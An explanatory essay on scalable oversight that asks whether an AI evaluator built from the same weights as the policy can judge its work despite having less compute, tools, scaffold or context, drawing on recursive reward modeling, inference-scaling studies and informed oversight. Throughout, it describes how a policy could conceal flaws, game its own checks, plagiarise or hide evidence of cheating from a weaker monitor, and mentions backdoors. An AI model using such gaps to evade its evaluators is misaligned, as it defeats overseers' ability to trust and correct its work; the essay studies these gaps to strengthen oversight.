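# When AI evaluators have less compute, search, tools or context than the AI systems they judge

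## Why would an evaluator built from the policy be expected to keep up with it?

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research concerned with judging an AI system's work on tasks that people cannot easily check. Developers need these judgements during training, when scores on a model's outputs guide how it changes, and after release, when someone has to decide whether to accept its work. Many proposals give some or all of the judging to a second AI system, often a copy of the first.

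Researchers call the system being judged the policy, a term from reinforcement learning (training by reward). *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) defines a policy as a mapping from the history of actions and observations to a probability distribution over the next action. For a language model, the history is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text. The evaluator is the AI system that judges the policy's work, either alone or as an assistant to a human judge.

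The standard way to train a language model on human judgement is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare or score the model's outputs, a reward model learns to predict their verdicts, and the policy learns to produce outputs that the reward model rates highly. This depends on people being able to tell good work from bad. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) said that some judgements will become too hard for them, such as finding every flaw in a large codebase or a scientific paper. Leike and colleagues noted that people may be unable to judge an outcome because it is very technical, like raw machine code, or very complex, like a folded protein, or because its effects arrive late, as when someone introduces a new gene into an ecosystem. An agent can also act faster than a person can review, as *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out. Even where experts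 could judge the work, there may be too few of them, a problem that Ye and Benton (2026) address in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*.

An evaluator that consistently misses a kind of error can also reward outputs that contain it. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) warned that models may learn to give outputs that look good to people but contain errors that people systematically overlook.

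### Recursive reward modeling

Leike and colleagues proposed a way to extend human judgement to harder tasks by stages. They called it recursive reward modeling, and it works like this:

1. Developers train an agent, A₁, on a task simple enough for people to judge unaided. People give feedback on its attempts, a reward model learns from the feedback, and A₁ learns from the reward model.
2. They set a new agent, A₂, a harder task. A person judges A₂'s attempts with help from A₁, which might summarise long material, supply background or solve a sub-problem that the person has carved off.
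3. These assisted judgements train a new reward model, and that reward model trains A₂.
4. The procedure repeats. At step k, agent Aₖ₋₁ helps a person to judge agent Aₖ.

The first example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading each draft in full would take the judge too long, so an assistant summarises the plot, checks the spelling, traces how the characters develop and assesses the flow of the prose. Each of those jobs is narrower than writing a novel. The scheme requires that, at every level, helping to judge Aₖ is easier than the task Aₖ performs.

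Leike returned to the idea in a 2023 talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, using a software example. One language model writes a codebase and another looks for bugs in it. A person who could never have found a bug can still confirm it once the second model points to the line and to an input that triggers the failure. Leike added that the second model might not find every bug, and that people can judge the codebase only to the extent that this model is good at finding bugs.

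The 2018 paper also requires the person to split the evaluation into parts that together cover everything that matters, because the new agent may push any neglected aspect in an arbitrary direction. It left open whether one agent's small mistakes grow into larger ones in the next. If the errors stay bounded, Leike and colleagues suggested, one could show that the whole chain is aligned with an argument like mathematical induction. OpenAI's researchers have used chapter summaries to help people judge summaries of whole books, but *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) still listed recursive reward modeling among the techniques that nobody had evaluated on realistic tasks.

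If the numbered procedure is taken literally, the assistant at each step is the previous agent, which is presumably weaker than the agent whose work it examines. Leike and colleagues suggested that developers could instead train all the agents together. The agents "may share model parameters or even be copies of the same agent", playing different parts in an adversarial game, so the assistant would no longer be a generation behind.

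How much depends on that assistant shows in the logical formula that they used to describe two levels of the scheme:

∃x ∀y φ(x, y)

Agent A₂ proposes a piece of work x, agent A₁ responds with some assistance y, and the person checks the result, φ. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) treats y as a critique, a written claim that the work has a particular flaw. The question is then whether there is an answer with no critique that a person would recognise as valid. That covers every critique anyone could write, but a real assistant writes only a handful. The person can therefore rely on a clean result only if the assistant would have found a damaging critique had there been one. If the two agents share weights, that is supposed to be a reason to think it would.

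### The shared-weights argument

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold what the model has learned. The argument from shared weights has three premises.

1. The evaluator runs on the same weights as the policy, so it has the same knowledge.
2. Because it has the same knowledge, any flaw that the policy knows of in its own work is a flaw that the evaluator knows of too.
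3. An evaluator that knows of a flaw can report it, in terms that a person can check.

If all three hold, the policy cannot get a flaw it knows about past a person assisted by such an evaluator. The conclusion covers only known flaws, because both copies may miss a mistake that the model does not know enough to recognize. The argument still addresses the more worrying case, a policy that has learned to produce work that looks right but is not.

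Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI stated the argument most plainly. They fine-tuned language models jointly to summarise what a passage says on a topic, state whether a summary has flaws, critique it, judge whether a critique is helpful, and revise the summary. The same weights therefore produced the summary and the critique. They wrote that joint training meant there was "no capability asymmetry between the base and critique models", where the base model is the one that summarises. They expected any mistake that the base model "knows about" to be "known" to the critique model as well. The quotation marks are theirs, and in their experiments a model knows of a flaw if it rates the answer as flawed when asked a yes-or-no question.

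In their setting, the critic and the summariser shared more than weights. Both read the same passage, and most training passages were under 2,048 tokens (a token is a short word or a piece of one). Neither had tools or wrote out any reasoning before answering. When the researchers tested the critic as an aid to human judges, they generated eight critiques for each summary, so the evaluator had more attempts than the policy. People found the planted flaw in deliberately misleading summaries 45% of the time with the critiques, against 27% without them. However, human writers had composed those summaries, so the result shows that this kind of critic is useful but not whether it would catch flaws hidden by a policy with the same weights.

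Versions of the argument now appear in other work. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two copies of a model, each rewarded for pointing out flaws in the other's output to a human judge. Ideally, if one copy slips in a subtle flaw, the other explains it. Some researchers build the evaluator from the same model as the policy without arguing for that choice. Ye and Benton, for example, had Claude Haiku 4.5 write plans for alignment experiments and also based the reward model that graded the plans on Claude Haiku 4.5.

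OpenAI's code reviewer is the case with the most daily use. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained models to write critiques of code, and that work shaped the methods of a reviewer that OpenAI later built into its coding agent, Codex. By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explained that the generator and reviewer are the same underlying model with different tasks, so they expect the "raw intelligence" of the two to increase in parallel. This is a claim about a trend, whereas Saunders and colleagues claimed equality at a single moment. It is attractive because, if they are right, every improvement in the policy also improves its supervision.

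Trębacz and colleagues were cautious about this expectation. They said they watch whether the reviewer keeps a real advantage when the models run and whether the model learns to game its own checks, but acknowledged that there is no clean, direct measurement of either. They also gave the reviewer the whole codebase and the means to run code, so it did not rely on shared weights alone.

Leike, who co-wrote both the 2018 and the 2022 papers, has also put conditions on the argument. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, a post from December 2022, he wrote that assisted humans have an advantage over "similarly smart AI generators" provided that evaluation is easier than generation. He also described a case in which similar ability does not help, a model that predicts biological processes in great detail but cannot explain its predictions. It could design a drug and a copy of it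 could help to assess the drug, but people would still not know whether the drug was safe without human trials, which would miss side effects that act very slowly. Saunders and colleagues had already seen signs of this gap between knowing and reporting in models that could tell an answer was flawed without saying what was wrong. Leike (2024) made a more guarded claim in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. He wrote that an agent of similar size to its monitor could not get away with anything if shady behaviour is easier to detect than to produce and the monitor is "fully elicited", meaning that everything it is capable of has been drawn out. Similar size does not guarantee this, because how much of a model's ability comes out on a given occasion also depends on what it has to work with.

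There is direct evidence that sharing weights with the policy helps an evaluator. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (November 2026) describes an "observer", a third role in the conversation beside the user and the assistant, which runs on the assistant's weights and answers questions about the assistant's behaviour. The paper measures detection by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen clean one; guessing scores 0.5. Across five tests, including lying under pressure and cheating on coding tasks, the observer averaged 0.907. Two larger models that received the same training data but did not share the weights averaged 0.684 and 0.647.

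That comparison probably overstates the benefit of sharing weights. An outside monitor with none of this training, reading only the transcript, reached 0.828, so learning from descriptions of a different model may have made the two larger models perform worse. When the detectors could reason before answering, the observer did only about as well as the outside monitor. The set-up also held constant most of what varies in practice, since the observer saw the assistant's entire context and the assistant answered without extended reasoning.

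### What the argument leaves out

In this argument, "knowledge" covers two things. Some of a policy's knowledge is in its weights, which every copy shares. It picks up the rest while it works, from the files it opens, the programs it runs and the approaches that fail. This second kind hardly exists when the task is to summarise a two-page passage, but it can be most of what matters in long agentic work.

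Suppose a company asks a coding agent to speed up a slow export feature in a repository of several hundred thousand lines. Over five hours, the agent reads about two hundred files, writes six versions of the change, runs the tests on each and keeps the one that passes. In the second hour, it opens a monthly billing script that relies on the order in which the old export listed its records. The final version changes that order. No test covers the script, and the agent's closing summary does not mention it. The company then gives another copy of the same model the task description and the final 140-line change, and asks whether to accept it.

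The agent and the evaluator have the same weights, and either could explain why the change will break the billing script if it could see the script. Only the agent has seen it, so the evaluator lacks the information it needs to catch the problem, whether the agent forgot about it or concealed it.

Even with the same weights, the evaluator and the policy differ in thinking time, number of attempts, tools and data, and history. The policy had five hours of inference compute, the computation used to run a trained model, while the evaluator may get three minutes. The policy made six attempts and submitted the one that did best on the tests, a procedure called best-of-n, so the evaluator sees only the version whose faults the tests were least able to catch. The policy's scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and memory, let it search the repository and run the code, while the evaluator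 has a page or two of text. The policy's trajectory, the full record of its reasoning, tool calls and their results, includes the moment when it read the billing script. The evaluator either never receives that record or receives one too long for its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once.

These gaps open and close separately. The company could give the evaluator the entire repository and still allow it only three minutes to look.

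## Do two AI systems with the same weights have the same capability?

For AI systems that work for hours with tools, weights are only one of several inputs to capability:

capability on a task = f(weights, scaffold, inference budget, tools, stored memory)

Tools and stored memory are listed separately because two copies of a model can run the same scaffold on different machines, one with the company's repository and last month's notes and the other with neither. Copies that share weights can still differ in the other four inputs. Researchers who measure agents already test the whole system. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, recorded the success rates of agents "consisting of an AI model and a scaffold", never of a model alone.

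### How each input adds capability

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it writes, so it does more computation when it writes a longer answer. It can use its earlier written steps in later ones, and it can notice a contradiction and go back. A larger budget also lets an agent take actions such as running the tests, reading the error and changing the code.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of n independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that solves a problem 20% of the time has about a 74% chance of solving it at least once in six attempts. To benefit, it needs some way to recognise the attempt that worked.

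Training can't have taught a model the contents of a file written yesterday, but a search tool can find the relevant passage and put it in the context window, where the model can use it.

A scaffold can start further copies of the model, called sub-agents, give each a part of the task and collect short reports. Each copy has its own context window, so together they can read far more than one copy could. Sub-agents can also act as advisors. In Triframe, one of METR's scaffolds, the agent consults one before every action.

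An agent can keep notes in a file, such as the command that builds a project or an approach that failed, and load them at the start of its next session. A fresh copy of the model starts without those notes.

### Putting a number on the difference

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit for gains of this kind, the compute-equivalent gain. They calculated it in four steps:

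1. Take a model trained with an amount of compute C and measure its performance, p.
2. Add the technique, such as a web browser, and measure the new performance, p*.
3. Estimate the training compute, C′, that a model without the technique would need to reach p*.
4. Divide. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

A gain of 5 means the technique helps as much on that benchmark as training with five times the compute. The researchers worked from published results rather than running their own experiments, often by finding a small model with the technique that beat a much larger one without it. Toolformer, for instance, is a model with 6.7 billion parameters (weights) that its makers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On factual, mathematical and date questions, it beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and took about 20 times as much compute to train.

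| Technique | What the model gains | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of running it, against the plain model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Calculator, search engine, other tools | Over 20 on factual, maths and date questions | Same |
| WebGPT | Web browser | Over 13 on one question-answering benchmark | Same |
| Memory retrieval | Similar text to consult while predicting | Over 43 on one data set, lower on others | Under 1.1 times |
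| Chain of thought | Step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many benchmarks | 10 times |
| LATS agent | Agent loop with search and memory | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | About 80 times |
| Verifier | Best-rated of 100 attempts | Over 26 on one maths benchmark | 200 times |

If the policy has a tool with a gain of 20 on some kind of question and its evaluator lacks the tool, the capability gap between them on those questions is as large as if the policy had taken 20 times as much compute to train.

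These estimates are dated, since they come from models from 2023 or earlier. Most are lower bounds, and Davidson and colleagues did not have high confidence in any single one. A gain on one benchmark is also narrower than the general improvement that more training brings. All of the estimates measure how well a model does a task, which may differ from how well it judges work on that task.

Thinking time has its own exchange rate. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, estimated that ten times as much inference compute improves performance about as much as three to ten times as much pre-training compute (pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text). The gains often level off after a few factors of ten. An earlier version of the paper, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), suggested a rule of thumb in orders of magnitude,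 or factors of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of pre-training compute + 0.7 × orders of inference compute

The coding agent in the export example worked for five hours and its evaluator had three minutes, a ratio of 100, or two orders of magnitude. Under the rule, that is equivalent to 1.4 orders of magnitude of pre-training, a factor of about 25. Ord's range gives anything from about 10 to 100. This estimate is rough because the benefit varies a lot between tasks and minutes are only a proxy for tokens. Still, a gap of that size is closer to the difference between a model and its predecessor than to the difference between two copies of the same model.

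### Inference at deployment and inference during training

Ord also distinguished two ways of using inference compute. Inference-at-deployment is extra computation on a user's request, which improves that answer but doesn't change the model's weights. Inference-during-training is extra computation that a developer uses to produce better work, which then becomes training data. This improves the weights themselves, so every copy of the model benefits, including one used as an evaluator.

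AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, improved through both search and training. It started from a network, M₀, that suggested likely moves from a board position. Two players each combined M₀ with a search through thousands of moves and countermoves, which made them much stronger than M₀ alone, and played 25,000 games against each other. The developers then trained the network to predict the moves that the search had chosen. Without search, the resulting network, M₁, played better than M₀, though not quite as well as M₀ with search. The developers then added search to M₁ and repeated the process.

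Suppose the evaluator is M₁ and the policy is M₁ with search. Training has given both systems most of what the previous round of search found, and the policy now searches further from that better starting point. Training doesn't make up for the extra inference the policy uses on the work under review. As long as the policy thinks for longer than its evaluator, each new generation begins with the same kind of gap between them.

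### One model, several budgets

Since 2025, researchers have measured these differences directly by varying a model's resources while keeping the model itself the same. The largest such study is *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). It tested six models on five benchmarks, using the same simple scaffold and budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per run. The researchers allowed repeated submissions, and in half the runs they told the model whether each submission was correct. They also used earlier AISI data from two cybersecurity tests.

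How much a larger token budget helped depended on the task. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised scores by 11.7 percentage points on average, though the test used only twelve problems and results varied widely between models. The gain was similar on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions. On HealthBench, where models answer medical queries, even a budget hundreds of times the usual one added almost nothing. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, going from about 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 points.

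That last figure covers a range where extra tokens add little performance, so it gives only limited support to the shared-weights argument. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, an account of the same research programme, reported that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. An evaluator with 16 million tokens would perform almost as well as a policy with 30 million, but an evaluator with 1 million could perform much worse.

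Feedback on whether an answer is right is also a resource. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised models' scores by 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 points without it. A coding agent gets similar feedback whenever it runs a test, but an evaluator that only reads the final code does not.

In AISI's cybersecurity tests, every doubling of the token budget added about the same amount to the success rate. A policy with 100 times its evaluator's budget is nearly seven doublings ahead. For the best models on these tasks, AISI estimated an 80% time horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, at which an AI agent is predicted to succeed with a given reliability, here 80%.

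Newer models also gain more from extra compute. For models released over the past year, AISI estimated that the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. So although a generator and reviewer built on the same model both improve with each release, the generator moves further ahead if the reviewer's budget is fixed and small. This complicates Trębacz and colleagues' expectation that the two will improve in parallel.

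*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's evidence on what public models can do in work relevant to AI research, and concludes that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. A time horizon describes an agent running in a scaffold on a given budget. Even a long time horizon gives no reason to expect the same weights to do as well when they read a page of text and answer at once.

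### A different effort level makes a different system

AISI's hacking exercise The Last Ones takes a human expert an estimated 20 hours. No model that AISI tested completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A developer who tested those models with a cap of 10 million would have concluded that none of them could do it, and could then have released one to customers who allow it 50 million. The customers' system would have the same weights as the tested one, but the test result would be wrong for it. METR (2026), a note on measuring ability, plots a model's score against the money, time or tokens spent, so a single test result is one point on a curve.

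Developers can make this error with both the policy and the evaluator. If a developer tests the policy at low effort, it will underestimate the system that the evaluator has to judge. If the developer tests the evaluator at the highest effort but then runs it at a lower setting because there are thousands of outputs to review, it will overestimate the evaluator. An AI reviewer's published error rates apply only to the effort level at which they were measured.

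### One model, several scaffolds

The scaffold can matter as much as the choice of model. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examined the public leaderboard of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems. For models that appeared with at least two scaffolds, the median gap between the best and worst scaffold was 15.6 percentage points. For scaffolds that appeared with several models, the median gap between the best and worst model was 12.0 points. Some of this is noise, but the scaffold gap is nearly three times the median difference of 5.4 points between repeat submissions of the same model and scaffold.

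The gap in scores is larger in some cases. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) ("harness" means scaffold) cites results from HAL, an agent leaderboard, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one scaffold and 34% in another. GPT-5 at medium effort scored 46% and 12% in the same two scaffolds. But different teams with different engineering budgets built the public scaffolds, so these comparisons cannot show which component made the difference.

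A scaffold can also change what a model is good at without changing how good it is overall. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimated an 84% probability that scaffolds cause more variation than models do on individual tasks, even though no scaffold was uniformly better. An evaluator with the same average score as its policy may therefore still be weak on problems the policy can solve if the two run in different scaffolds.

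### What can be said for the premise

Weights do limit what a scaffold can achieve. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data*, concluded from earlier experiments that a few worked examples can bring out strong performance only where the skill is already within the base model's reach. In The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped making progress before using up its 100 million tokens, apparently because it lacked the ability to go further. Replacing the model can improve results when extra effort no longer does. According to the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), switching from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 within one coding scaffold raised the SWE-bench score from 49.0% to 73.2%.

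There is good reason to build an evaluator from the policy's own model instead of a weaker one, because a copy has the same upper limit as the policy, while a smaller model may be unable to follow the work at any budget. But two systems with the same limit perform equally only if both get close to it. The limit also moves as developers learn to use more inference compute. According to Forethought's article, OpenAI had shown o3 using 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model.

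A second defence is that a scaffold is only software. Whoever runs the policy has its prompts, tools and control loop, and can run the evaluator inside them. This is correct, and it makes scaffold differences the easiest to remove, although running the whole system again costs money. The choice of scaffold also matters, because some models do best in the one their developer built. *AgencyBench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 did 20.5% better on ten scenarios in Anthropic's own agent software than in the benchmark's general-purpose scaffold. If a company deploys a model in the developer's scaffold but runs the evaluator in one it built itself, the evaluator may lose that advantage.

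The most interesting defence is that scaffolds seem to matter less as models improve. In the survey's figures, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% on SWE-bench depending on the scaffold, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. The later range mixes two models, so the true spread for either could be smaller still. Other evidence points the same way:

- METR (2026) compared its own general scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the specialised products of Anthropic and OpenAI, and found that neither product gave its maker's model a longer time horizon. One of METR's scaffolds, ReAct, is a bare loop in which the agent acts, sees the result and acts again.
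- *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reported robust performance for one model in eight configurations from six families of scaffold.
- *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds and found that the scaffold mainly changed the cost. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one and 2.6 million in another.

McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models gained less than older ones from splitting a fixed budget over ten independent runs. This held on all five benchmarks, and the newest models sometimes did worse than in a single long run.

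The scaffolds in these studies all let the model run commands, read files and see results. One well-made set of such tools worked about as well as another, but this finding does not extend to an evaluator that receives only a prompt and a block of text. The effect of budget is growing, because newer models gain more from additional tokens in a single run. The premise that the same weights give the same capability is therefore becoming safer with respect to scaffold design and less safe with respect to inference compute. Scaffold design also affects how much compute an evaluator needs, since one whose scaffold uses twice as many tokens per solved task would need twice the budget to keep up.

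### What a matched comparison must specify

McFadyen and colleagues recommended comparing models with the same budgets and the same rules for submissions and feedback, and stating how the compute is divided between one long run and several short ones. To compare a policy with its evaluator, a developer also has to list the scaffold, the environment and any information the policy had collected. Small details of the environment matter. One scaffold in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* stopped any command after 30 seconds. Two others supplied a version of Node, a program that runs JavaScript, that differed from the grader's, and 13 trials failed as a result.

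In the export example, the comparison looks like this:

| What to specify | The coding agent | Its evaluator | What a match would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | One version of the model | The same version | Nothing more, if later fine-tuning is the same |
| Effort and budget | Five hours | Three minutes | The same effort setting, token limit and time limit |
| Attempts and feedback | Six versions, with test results for each | One reading, no feedback | Several reviews, a way to test each finding and a rule for combining them |
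| Scaffold | Agent loop with search and code execution | One prompt | The same loop, sub-agents and method of shortening long histories |
| Tools and environment | The repository and the means to run it | None | The same files, permissions, software versions and command limits |
| Stored memory | Any notes from earlier sessions | None | The same notes |
| History | Every file opened, including the billing script | The task description and a 140-line change | The full trajectory |

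The evaluator and the agent match only in their weights. An evaluator that matched the agent on every row could redo the whole job at about the same price, but the company may not need that. With the repository and a search tool, a copy of the model could look for every script that uses the export, open the billing script and see that it depends on the old order of the records. That might take a few minutes and a single attempt.

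## Does checking an answer take less work than finding it?

An evaluator with three minutes can supervise an agent that worked for five hours only if judging the work takes no more than about a hundredth of the effort of doing it. Leike's hopes for assisted human judgement similarly depend on evaluation being easier than generation. On tasks where it is, the evaluator does not need the policy's budget, and the gaps in thinking time and attempts matter much less. Otherwise, an evaluator with a small budget cannot supervise the policy adequately, even if it has the same weights.

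### Leike's case

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike supports the claim with examples of areas where it seems to hold, beginning with mathematics, rather than a general proof. A yes-or-no question belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows only as a polynomial in the size of the question. One example is whether any setting of 100 true-or-false variables meets every condition on a list. There are 2¹⁰⁰ settings, about 10³⁰, and every known method takes exponentially more work in the worst case as the number of variables grows. Checking a proposed setting takes one pass through the list. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which means that some problems whose answers can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly.

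His other examples come from ordinary life. A sport needs an audience that can tell who is winning, even though the audience plays far worse than the players. Buyers compare smartphones they could never build. Employers judge their staff in a small fraction of the time the staff spend working. Leike argued that if those judgments weren't informative, promotions and firings would be close to random, and companies would lose out by bothering with them.

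Academic research is the example closest to Leike's purpose, since he wants AI systems to do alignment research and people to judge it. He estimated that a paper at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours of work. Four reviewers spending three hours each would take 12 hours in total. The conference tested its review process by having two committees judge the same papers. By Leike's figures, the committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time, and on accepting the most highly rated papers 94% of the time. People who compared outputs from OpenAI's models agreed with one another 70 to 80% of the time.

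Twelve hours is about 1% of 1,000, close to the coding evaluator's ratio of three minutes to five hours. But 77% agreement is a weaker result than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the submissions at random would agree 62.5% of the time (0.25² + 0.75²). At 77% agreement, each committee would reject about 46% of the papers that the other accepted. Two committees can also agree because both missed the same error. Leike said only that the figures support his claim for the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS. About 1% of the effort produced a real signal, which might be good enough to train on if the errors are random, but a company would not want to accept a change to its billing system on that basis.

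### Asymmetry of verification

The AI researcher Jason Wei treats the ease of checking as a property that varies from task to task. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, he sorts tasks by how the work of checking compares with the work of solving:

| Task | Work to produce an answer | Work to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku or crossword | Many trials against the constraints | Trivial |
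| The code behind a site like Instagram | Years for a team of engineers | A layperson can quickly see whether the site works |
| BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online | Often hundreds of websites | Often a direct search for the proposed answer |
| Adding two 900-digit numbers | One long sum | The same sum again |
| Some data-processing programs | Writing the program | About as long, to follow someone else's code |
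| An essay full of factual claims | Writing it | Possibly longer, to check every claim |
| A new diet | One sentence | Years of study |

The Instagram example shows that whether checking an answer takes less work than finding it depends on which property matters. A layperson can see that the photographs load but not whether the site leaks passwords.

Preparation can reduce the work of checking. With an answer key, a judge can mark a competition problem at a glance. With thorough tests, a program can check code that would be tedious to read. A team that spends eight hours writing tests and uses them on 1,000 changes has spent about half a minute per change. But preparation may not cover every case. A list of famous Dutch footballers speeds up the marking of "name a Dutch soccer player", but somebody still has to look up the players who are not on it. Tests similarly check only what their writers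 thought of, and nobody at the company in the export example had written one for the billing script.

Wei also proposes a "verifier's law", by which the ease of training an AI system on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. A task is verifiable if people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result tracks quality closely, and the checker can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. He expects AI to become much stronger at such tasks than at others. If he is right, policies should improve fastest where their work is easiest to check. The law also applies to evaluators, so developers can most easily train an evaluator where they can already check its verdicts with little effort, which is where they need it least.

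### Where checking is as hard as doing

The mathematical example doesn't show how many real tasks have answers that are easy to check, because NP contains only such problems by definition. Even within NP, a quick check is guaranteed only when the answer is "yes". If no setting of the 100 variables meets the conditions, there may be no short proof of that.

Many judgements about quality are negative claims of this kind, such as that the code has no security hole or that the literature review omits no important study. The formula for recursive reward modeling has the same form, since work is good only if no valid critique of it exists. One valid critique is enough to show that the work is bad, but finding it takes a search, just as producing the work did. In Leike's codebase example, the assistant does the searching, so how easily a person can confirm a bug is a poor guide to how much compute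 the assistant needs.

Checking a program can be harder than writing one. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will stop. Rice's theorem extends this result to every non-trivial property of what programs do. However, both results concern arbitrary programs. A reviewer can send back any program whose behaviour is unclear, and a policy can write clear programs to get approval, so the theorems do not show that reviewing a cooperative author's work is hard. They matter more when the author is trying to hide something.

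Leike listed several exceptions to his principle. Writing a signature is easier than judging whether one is genuine. Encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, but telling whether a given block of data is an encrypted picture of a dog is very hard. Buyers of nutritional supplements cannot judge the contents without laboratory equipment, and the market is full of poor products.

He gave most weight to work that an adversary designed to deceive. Go programs that beat the best human players have simple weaknesses that an opponent can exploit. Someone who controls only the random numbers used to train a model can plant a backdoor in it, a hidden behaviour that a chosen signal triggers. A reviewer who has never heard of this attack would find nothing wrong in the training code.

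Leike also left open how much easier evaluation is than generation when there is no feedback from the real world. If reviewers suspect that code contains a trap, they cannot just run it to find out. They have to read it first, and Leike thought that rewriting it from scratch might take less effort than finding a hidden flaw. A rewrite gives the company code it can trust, but it does not evaluate the original code, which training a policy requires.

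When a question has one right answer, as the long sum does, the evaluator can check an answer by solving the problem itself and comparing, so checking never has to take more work than that. This limit doesn't apply to tasks with many good answers, because the evaluator's answer may differ from the policy's when both are good.

### Informed oversight

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave the name "informed oversight" to the problem of judging work when its quality depends on how the AI system produced it. In his plagiarism example, a developer wants a system to make original pictures, but the system opens an obscure painting, alters the colours and framing, and submits the result. An evaluator that knows far more about art than the system may still rate the picture highly, because the only thing wrong with it is where it came from. The system had to open only one file, but to catch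 the plagiarism from the picture alone, the evaluator might have to search everything ever published.

A log of the files the policy opened would expose the copying, but no log would show it if the policy had memorised the painting during training. An evaluator with the same weights may have memorised the painting too, but that helps only if the evaluator recognises it in the altered picture.

The Arbital entry *Informed oversight* states the problem more formally. A strong agent B oversees a weaker agent A. Agent A chooses an output y, whose true value is U(y), and receives the reward B(y). The arrangement works if B's score is an "efficient" estimate of the true value relative to A, meaning that A cannot predict where B's score will be wrong. B can fail this test even though it is smarter, because A may have thoughts that B does not while choosing y.

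One of Arbital's examples is a Sudoku puzzle with many solutions. Agent A solves it and submits only part of its solution. The part is good if it fits into some complete solution. Agent B, the evaluator, can solve the puzzle too, but its solution will usually conflict with A's part even when that part is good, so B can't judge the part by redoing the work.

The oracle model is an extreme case of the same difficulty. Let O be a function that anyone can query, whose outputs look random and reveal nothing about the inputs. In practice, a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 serves as O. The developer values any string that equals O(111x) for some x.

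1. The policy picks any x, puts 111 in front of it and queries O once. It submits the output, y.
2. The evaluator sees only y. It has no better method than to try inputs until one of them gives y.
3. If x is 100 bits long, there are about 10³⁰ inputs to try. An evaluator with a million times the policy's budget can make a million queries, and its chance of finding the right input is about one in 10²⁴.

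Here the policy can solve the evaluator's problem by handing over x, which the evaluator confirms with one query. This no longer works if the developer instead values strings that do not come from a short input beginning with 111. An honest policy picks a string at random and cannot prove that it did. A dishonest policy queries O on such an input and submits the output. The input would prove that it cheated, so it has every reason not to reveal it. The evaluator cannot tell the two strings apart, so it has to give them the same score. Plagiarism raises the same problem, because the source painting proves copying but no document proves originality. A comment on the Arbital entry raises the practical question of how to get a policy to present the arguments against its own work.

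Cryptographers design hash functions so that the output shows no trace of the input. A copied picture still resembles the original, so an image search can find a near match among billions of pictures without examining each one. The oracle model therefore describes the worst case, and ordinary work will usually be easier to check.

An evaluator can also start out ahead of the policy and lose its lead once the policy begins to think. Suppose there are 10,000 unusual arguments about a certain kind of plan, and each line of thought has a one-in-100,000 chance of reaching any particular one. A policy that follows 300 lines of thought will find about 30 of these arguments, and it builds its plan on one of them. An evaluator that follows 3,000 lines of thought, ten times as many, has only a 3% chance of reaching that argument, because it needs the specific one the policy used, while the policy could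 have used any of them. Sharing weights does not help, since the calculation already assumes that both systems have the same chance of reaching each argument per line of thought.

That estimate is too pessimistic when the evaluator can recover the argument from the output itself, as with a finished proof. But a plan that exploits an unusual loophole may not reveal the reasoning behind it. The estimate also assumes that the evaluator cannot read the policy's reasoning.

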